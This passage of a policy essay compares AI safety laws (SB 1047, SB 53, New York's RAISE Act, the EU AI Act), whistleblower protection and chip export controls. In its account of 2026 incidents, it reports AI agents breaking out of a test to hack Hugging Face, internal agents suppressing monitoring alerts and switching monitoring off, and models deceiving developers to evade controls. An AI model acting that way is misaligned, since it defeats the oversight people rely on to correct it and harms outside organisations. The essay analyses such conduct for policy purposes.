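Political control is another danger. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics feared that officials would alter or suppress its findings. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that an administration could use its say over early access against companies it dislikes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier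 models* notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court.

The NSA also decides both what the classified threshold is and which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations independently. These centres already work with classified material and don't take money from the developers they would assess, though adding them would take time. Some secrecy is useful, since developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, how they decide, and what they find.

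### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Lashkari doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety spending from AI development. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces some risks, but it also improves the product, which may attract more investment and speed up development of the next model. The commenter who asked about risk reduction per dollar feared that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety would do more harm than good, and noted that many people in the field already accuse each other of making the danger worse.

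This objection should trouble pessimists more than optimists. An accelerationist would welcome a safety grant that also produced a better model, but for a pessimist the same grant could bring the danger closer. Research funding is therefore not automatically a no-regret measure for pessimists, even though they ask for it most often.

Funders can reduce the risk of speeding up AI development by favouring work that helps people detect or contain bad behaviour by AI systems, such as evaluation and monitoring. Public grants are also so small compared with private investment that they are unlikely to have much effect on the industry's overall pace.

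### Testing models or studying harm

People who agree to fund research may still disagree about what to study. Pessimists tend to want tests of the models themselves, because they expect the worst failures to come from abilities nobody has yet used in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence about real attackers, which a simulated network can't supply. They would learn more from records of actual attacks and studies of which defences stopped them.

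Present budgets are small enough for a rich country to fund both model tests and studies of past harm without taking a position on the risk. Tests alone could show that a model can complete an attack, but not whether attacks are becoming more common. Studies of past harm would miss an ability that first appears in an unreleased model, as happened with the Hugging Face incident.

AI agents need both kinds of study, because the damage they do depends on the systems they can reach. Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even when they are only booking a flight. Testers have usually checked whether the agent booked the right flight, but an agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way. Testers will find such mistakes only by examining every step the agent took.

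## The record of transparency laws for frontier AI

Government testers in the United States and Britain see only what AI companies choose to show them. A law can require companies to report serious accidents and to publish how they manage severe risks. California enacted the first such law for frontier models in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill.

### SB 1047 and the veto

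State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have banned the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

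AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety supported the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, also supported it. Wiener argued that people tend to wait for technology to do harm before acting. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among the opponents, who complained that the bill threatened innovation and imposed "technically infeasible requirements". The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have put California's position as the global centre of innovation at tremendous risk. Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of the state's representatives in Congress also took the unusual step of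 intervening.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, but not to small models making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

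Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His objection about how models are used resembles the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the risks come mainly from deployment. A pessimist could share his worry about smaller models, but would probably conclude that the bill should cover more of them.

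### What SB 53 kept and dropped

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state find a better approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). In June 2025, Bommasani and Singer presented the working group's advice, which they summed up as "trust but verify". Companies would manage their own risks, and outsiders would get enough information to check their claims. The group wanted to keep SB 1047's whistleblower protections but didn't mention its shutdown requirement.

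Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this advice closely. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and the state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions had been removed.

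| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Release | None if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No safety standard; publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None; describe any use of outside assessors |
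| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Companies renting out computing power | Must check large customers | No such duty |
| Largest penalty | A share of the model's computing cost, starting at 10% | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, though mainly staff who work on risk |

SB 53 kept the 10²⁶ threshold, although it had been Newsom's main objection a year earlier. It even reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. More importantly, covered companies now have to describe their precautions but don't have to meet anyone else's safety standard. Optimists can accept this more easily because the law has much less power to stop harmless models, but it also has less power to stop dangerous ones.

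### How SB 53 works

California's SB 53 defines two groups of companies (AGORA, 2025). A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

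The main duties are:

- Large developers publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and risks from using models inside the company. They review it at least once a year.
- All frontier developers publish a report when they release a new model, covering its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved.
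- Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.
- All frontier developers report *critical safety incidents* to the same office within 15 days of discovering them.
- No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

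A company can remove trade secrets and security details from the published documents, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model above the threshold without having to publish a framework, and it couldn't be fined under this clause for hiding an incident. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might matter more than the fine.

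The law also lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. This requirement would not prevent a change like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. Critics can examine the justification, but no official has to approve it.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion. Theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a company's best model without the company having to report the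 theft to California within 15 days, which is a serious omission for pessimists and security hawks.

The remaining kind of incident, which involves no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The changes removed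 the release ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no record yet.

The European Union has stronger powers under its AI Act, which has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models since August 2025. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, while xAI signed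 only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. These rules would suit pessimists better than California's. Optimists who worry about delay would object most to the Commission's power to order a model withdrawn, because officials could misjudge a harmless product and hold it back.

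### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 turned voluntary promises into legal duties on January 1, 2026, and the first public dispute about one of these duties came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released the week before.

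GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards to keep models with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect ones.

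The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

Before 2026, this dispute would have been about whether a company had kept its word. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can face a fine, so a court might have to decide what OpenAI's sentence meant. OpenAI's good faith might not be enough to win, because the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers misleading statements, not breaches of the framework. A court might also have to decide whether the explanation in the safety report clarified the framework, as OpenAI says, or changed it, which would have required its own published justification.

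Nobody outside the government knows whether an investigation followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny one, and California has apparently not penalised any company under SB 53.

The dispute also shows how enforcing a company's own promises can lead it to promise less. Suppose one company writes that it will apply six named safeguards to every model with high cyber risk, while another writes that it will consider appropriate safeguards. The first has told the public more, but it has also taken on more legal risk, since only the second can be almost sure of complying. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

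A regulator could reduce this problem by setting a minimum level of detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how much detail frameworks must include as one of the main choices California still has to make. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the current minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", with the conditions that companies be honest about the plan and not violate it.

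### The agent incidents of 2026

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone about the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Pho, the state said the incident fell short of the reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of them triggered the law either.

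The reason is fairly clear from the statute. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to provoke deception. But a company could argue that its agents hadn't deceived it, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty to publish a report on each model didn't help, because it applies only at release and one of the models was an internal prototype.

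The public learned about the attack anyway. Hugging Face detected it, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21 and later published detailed reports. But Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the matter secret. The case is therefore weak evidence for the optimistic view that companies will disclose serious incidents without a legal duty. An incident that stayed inside OpenAI's own systems would be a better test of voluntary disclosure.

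Wiener told Pho that SB 1047 would have been the better law, and on this point he has a good case. The bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, a critical failure of its controls, and the theft of its weights. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that too, but nobody had to be hurt first. SB 1047 would also have imposed duties before training, when a law that applies only from release has no effect.

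A month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Several news reports called this a reversal. OpenAI did oppose SB 1047, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente con Hugging Face* points out that the company's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which also opposed SB 1047, had already called on August 3 for a law that would force AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

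California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws instead. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he counts 80 known incidents. He argues that the attack was a predictable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI says it has been open about what happened and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

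News accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under SB 53, possibly because that law's penalty clause offers only fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit offers some encouragement to optimists who expect ordinary institutions to cope with AI, since a general consumer protection law reached conduct that the specialised AI law missed. However, it did so four months after the attack, and a court hasn't yet decided whether Bonta is right.

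The suit is also evidence of how much information SB 53 gives the government. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Even if both descriptions are fair, California still had to use a subpoena to investigate a major AI incident, despite having a working disclosure law.

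OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If they did this deceptively, it would fit SB 53's clause on deception better than the Hugging Face attack does. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an anonymised summary each year from January 2027. Until then, nobody outside the government and the companies can say how many reports have been filed under the law.

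### Does the law only repeat what companies already did?

The leading companies had published safety frameworks and model reports for years before SB 53. The legislature acknowledged this in the law, which lets companies use the system cards they already publish with new models as their transparency reports. A critic can therefore say that the law mostly required companies to continue what they were doing.

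That is largely true of the first year, but it leaves out two possible benefits. A company can no longer stop publishing without breaking the law, which matters most when competition is intense or it has bad news to report. The legislature also found that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient. SB 53 requires every developer it covers to address the same subjects, though it doesn't ensure that what they write is useful.

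*Trust but Verify* defends the law mainly as a source of evidence. Disclosure should help governments decide what to do next, but only if the evidence reaches someone who can use it. The Carnegie report says California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined Anthropic, so the report's support for the law's basic approach isn't fully independent of the industry.

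In the earlier invented example, disclosure reduced the loss in the severe world from 100 to 70. SB 53's first year provides little support for an effect that large. The law has given critics a legal argument against one release, but no one has shown that it prevented or delayed a dangerous act by any model. However, it is hard to credit a law for a catastrophe that never happens, and a year is a short time. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

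### The burden on developers

The opposite criticism is that these laws make companies pay to manage a speculative risk. It was strongest against SB 1047, the vetoed bill, which would have required yearly audits and could have blocked a release. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the same day as its model, so compliance needn't delay the release. Accelerationists therefore lose much less under SB 53 than they would have under SB 1047.

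Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce, so the estimate here is deliberately high. If a company needed 20 full-time employees to write the documents, handle incidents and answer officials, at $500,000 each, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company in the law's upper group and 0.05% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The true extra cost is probably much lower for companies that were already publishing such documents.

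If ten companies each spent that much, the total would be $100 million, or about 30 cents per American. On Jones's method of valuing lives, someone who puts the risk of death from AI at only 0.01% would value removing it at $1,000 per person. The law would then be worth its cost if it removed about 1/3,400 of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would get nothing for the 30 cents, except perhaps better information about ordinary cyberattacks, so on these numbers SB 53 is low-regret but not quite no-regret.

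Compliance would cost more if many states wrote conflicting laws, a concern OpenAI raised in 2025. A company might then have to write several versions of each report and follow several definitions of an incident. New York reduced this problem by moving its text towards California's, though a state that copies another's law can also copy its gaps. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept reports made under equivalent federal rules if Congress or an agency creates them.

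There is no sign that SB 53 has driven AI companies or their investors away. The Los Angeles Times cites an August 2026 report that AI companies in California had attracted $366 billion in venture capital that year, half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic. Investment might have been higher without the law, and a boom this large could hide a modest loss of investment. Still, the figures make the warnings about California's place in the industry look exaggerated for a law like SB 53, though they don't show what SB 1047 would have done.

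Pessimists, by contrast, complain that SB 53 imposes too few burdens. A company can publish a framework, follow it, report a serious incident on time and then continue training the same model. The legislators who wrote the California and New York laws seem to share some of this concern. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Wiener, New York's Alex Bores, and Daniel Didech, who wrote a later Illinois law requiring outside audits, asked AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development. They wanted third parties to verify it, and they said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

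## The record of whistleblower protection at AI companies

Transparency laws such as SB 53 rely mostly on what AI companies report about themselves. Employees are another source, and often the only people who know when a company's public account is wrong. But an employee who speaks up may lose their job, and in 2024 people leaving OpenAI risked losing money they had already earned.

### The exit agreements of 2024

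In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. One departing employee, Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. The promise bound only OpenAI, so other AI companies could still ask their staff to sign similar agreements.

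A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about confidentiality agreements and a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

### What ordinary law leaves out

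The United States has no general whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. Employees of private AI companies are usually protected only if they report an offence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help staff of listed companies, but only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of financial regulators' rules. California's general statute also covers only lawbreaking. New York's whistleblower law is broader, which partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower protection in the state's RAISE Act.

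Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could trick its new model into planning cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee fired for reporting this to the government would have any legal recourse.

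Under SB 53, false statements about catastrophic risk and breaches of a company's own safety framework can now be illegal in California, so any employee can report them under the state's general whistleblower statute, whatever their job. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, that statute could have protected an OpenAI engineer who had good reason to think the company had breached its framework and told the attorney general. Transparency laws therefore extend whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers, because they make more kinds of conduct illegal. The imagined cyberattacks might still fall outside SB 53, since they cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

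### Who can report what

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) go further and protect some reports of dangers that break no law. Both are in force, and the Connecticut act's whistleblower section took effect on October 1, 2026. The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do the same, but it is still a bill.

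| | California | Connecticut | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a lawful danger | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Much the same group | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | The same, but with a narrower definition of catastrophic risk | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security; weak security around leading AI technology |
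| Who can receive the report | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | No outside recipient named for these reports | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large developers, with monthly updates | Required at large developers by January 1, 2027 | Not required |
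| Remedy | The employee can sue, ask for an immediate court order and recover legal fees | The attorney general can seek a court order and up to $1,000 per violation | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |

California's SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly. Suppose an engineer whose job is to make training faster notices that a model is evading its monitors. If the company has broken no law, SB 53 doesn't protect the engineer for reporting the danger, although a colleague on the risk team would be protected for reporting the same thing. Because the company assigns responsibilities, it also influences who is protected. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees, and OpenAI's exit agreements would have silenced former employees. The anonymous channel may not conceal who filed a detailed report if only five people work on the risk it describes.

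Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. To be protected in California, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the risk was catastrophic as SB 53 defines it. The federal bill requires only a reasonable belief in a "substantial and specific" danger, and courts haven't interpreted that phrase in older laws as meaning a catastrophe.

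Connecticut's law is weaker than California's in several ways. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk omits models that evade their developer's control, the danger many pessimists worry about most. The law also targets rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation, so read literally, it might not cover a manager who retaliates without one. The fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the whistleblower section doesn't give a dismissed employee a right to sue.

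The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and it can protect someone who goes public about an imminent danger. Whistleblowers must still suspect a breach of the law, but this requirement matters less in Europe because ignoring a severe risk could itself breach the AI Act.

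None of the three American texts protects a warning to the press. The federal bill would stop companies from using contracts to take away the rights the bill creates, but those rights cover only reports to officials and within the company. A non-disparagement agreement might still prevent a former employee from giving an interview, and the freedom to do so is much of what Kokotajlo had refused to give up.

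### Proving retaliation

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee in such a case would normally struggle to prove retaliation because the employer controls most of the evidence.

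SB 53 eases this problem by shifting the burden of proof. The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. The federal bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects aviation workers.

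This might not have helped the OpenAI executive in California, since her concerns about child safety probably didn't amount to a catastrophic risk. She would have a better argument under the federal bill, which covers general dangers to public health and safety. But she would first have to complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court only if the department didn't reach a final decision within 180 days. A Californian employee can ask a judge for temporary relief straight away, and the judge has to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence.

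### Why so many different people support it

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the federal bill on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

Supporters of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act have different reasons for backing it. Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in 2024 about the company's confidentiality agreements, and he wants insiders to help Congress keep up with the industry. A conservative who distrusts large technology companies can see the agreements as private censorship. Coons's office (2025) quotes him as worrying that the companies know much more about the risks than regulators and the public do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for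 AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups, including the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League and AI safety groups such as Encode. Security hawks can support the bill because it protects employees who report that a foreign government could steal a model.

Even people who oppose most AI regulation have viewed whistleblower protection favourably. One is Obernolte, who drove a 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws. Bullock and Arnold report that Dean Ball and the venture capitalist Martin Casado, of Andreessen Horowitz, reacted well to AI whistleblower bills, including SB 53 before it passed. A ban on retaliation doesn't delay a product or prescribe how to build one, so accelerationists lose very little. Narayanan and Kapoor include whistleblower protection among the measures that help however AI develops.

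California and Connecticut passed their protections as parts of much larger bills, so the votes on those bills don't show how popular whistleblower protection is by itself. The AI Policy Institute's poll is better evidence. About seven in ten voters in each party favoured whistleblower protection.

### The federal bill's slow progress

The bill has not passed Congress despite broad support. It went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action more than a year later. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A House draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections, along with a disputed plan to preempt state laws. Its drafters split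 it into separate bills, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none had reached the House floor.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Objections stopped several unrelated bills in the Senate's last week before the election, including one on children's safety online (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). Grassley's bill was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then have allies in control of the Senate, where Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

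### Little evidence of use so far

California hasn't yet published any count of reports under SB 53. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymised summary each year of the employee reports his office has reviewed. The summary needn't cover reports that stayed inside a company or went to a federal agency, so even a total of zero wouldn't show that nobody had used the law. Outsiders may also never hear about reports that succeeded, where an employee reported a fault and the company fixed it.

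Whistleblower protection has a longer record in finance. By mid-2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. This suggests that insiders can tell regulators a great deal even in an industry with detailed rules. But the SEC offers money as well as protection, and none of the American AI texts provides a reward. An AI employee might earn an SEC award by reporting that a company had misled investors, but probably not by reporting a dangerous model. The SEC's results are weak evidence that a ban on retaliation alone would persuade employees with valuable equity to come forward.

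The history of financial law also suggests that the first version of a whistleblower law is unlikely to be enough. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and added stronger protections after the 2008 crisis, and the SEC later made rules against the tactics companies used to buy silence. The group AIWI supports the federal AI bill but wants it to protect other kinds of people besides employees and contractors.

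### Secrets, false alarms and officials who can't act

A disgruntled employee might use a whistleblower law as cover for handing trade secrets to a competitor. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill deals with this by limiting who can receive a report, and the bill also protects only lawful acts. These limits protect against disclosure to competitors better than against leaks, because the bill allows reports to any member of Congress, and a report on weak security would describe what a spy wants to know. A secure channel for such reports would reduce the danger.

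Employees can also be wrong. The federal bill and SB 53 require reasonable grounds but not proof, so officials should expect some false alarms. Suppose they receive 100 mistaken reports for every one that reveals a serious danger, and each report costs $10,000 to investigate. Finding the real danger then costs about $1 million, a tenth of what American agencies will spend to prevent one death. Employers may worry more that an employee will file a report to avoid a deserved dismissal. The strict burden of proof on employers makes that tactic more attractive, although under SB 53 a temporary court order can't prevent a company from disciplining someone for unrelated conduct.

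The hardest objection for pessimists is that a report is useful only if somebody can act on it. If an employee tells California's attorney general that a model is dangerous, but the company has followed its framework, SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to stop the release. He might use another law, as he did over the Hugging Face attack, and an insider's information could strengthen such a case. Congress can hold hearings and write new laws, but both take time. There may also be fewer employees to notice problems if AI takes over most of the research inside these companies.

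## The record of export controls on AI chips

Limits on selling AI chips to China can cost Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, billions of dollars, while whistleblower protection costs AI companies very little. The history of the chip limits is therefore a better test of whether support for a measure survives when the measure is expensive.

### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department decides which chips need an export licence mainly by how fast they calculate. Its measure, *total processing performance*, is twice a chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the bit length of each operation. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's H100 and H200 at about 15,800 and its newer B300 at 54,000. Officials can refuse licences for a chip by default or consider each application on its merits, so they can open or close a market without changing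 the performance limits.

Other rules depend on the buyer. The department's Entity List names companies that need special permission to receive American technology. For years, a listed company could get around this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) describes a September 2025 rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later, the government suspended that rule for a year as part of trade talks with Beijing, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

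Chips are much harder to control once they have left the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the rules depend on somebody being able to verify who is using an exported chip and notice if it reaches China through a third country, but provide no means of doing either. Chinese companies have also been able to get computing power without importing banned chips, by renting time on chips in foreign data centres or by designing their own chips and paying foreign factories to make them.

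### A lead over China or time for safety work

Security hawks support the controls because they want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Pessimists can support them because a large lead would let an American company hold back a dangerous model for more testing without a Chinese rival overtaking it. The controls also limit how many organisations can train such a model.

Hawks and many safety advocates agree on this, but optimists and pessimists in general do not. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the controls as a form of nonproliferation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls haven't slowed China and that American companies should be free to compete there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In Nvidia's view, Chinese developers who can buy American chips stay dependent on American technology,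 while a ban gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market.

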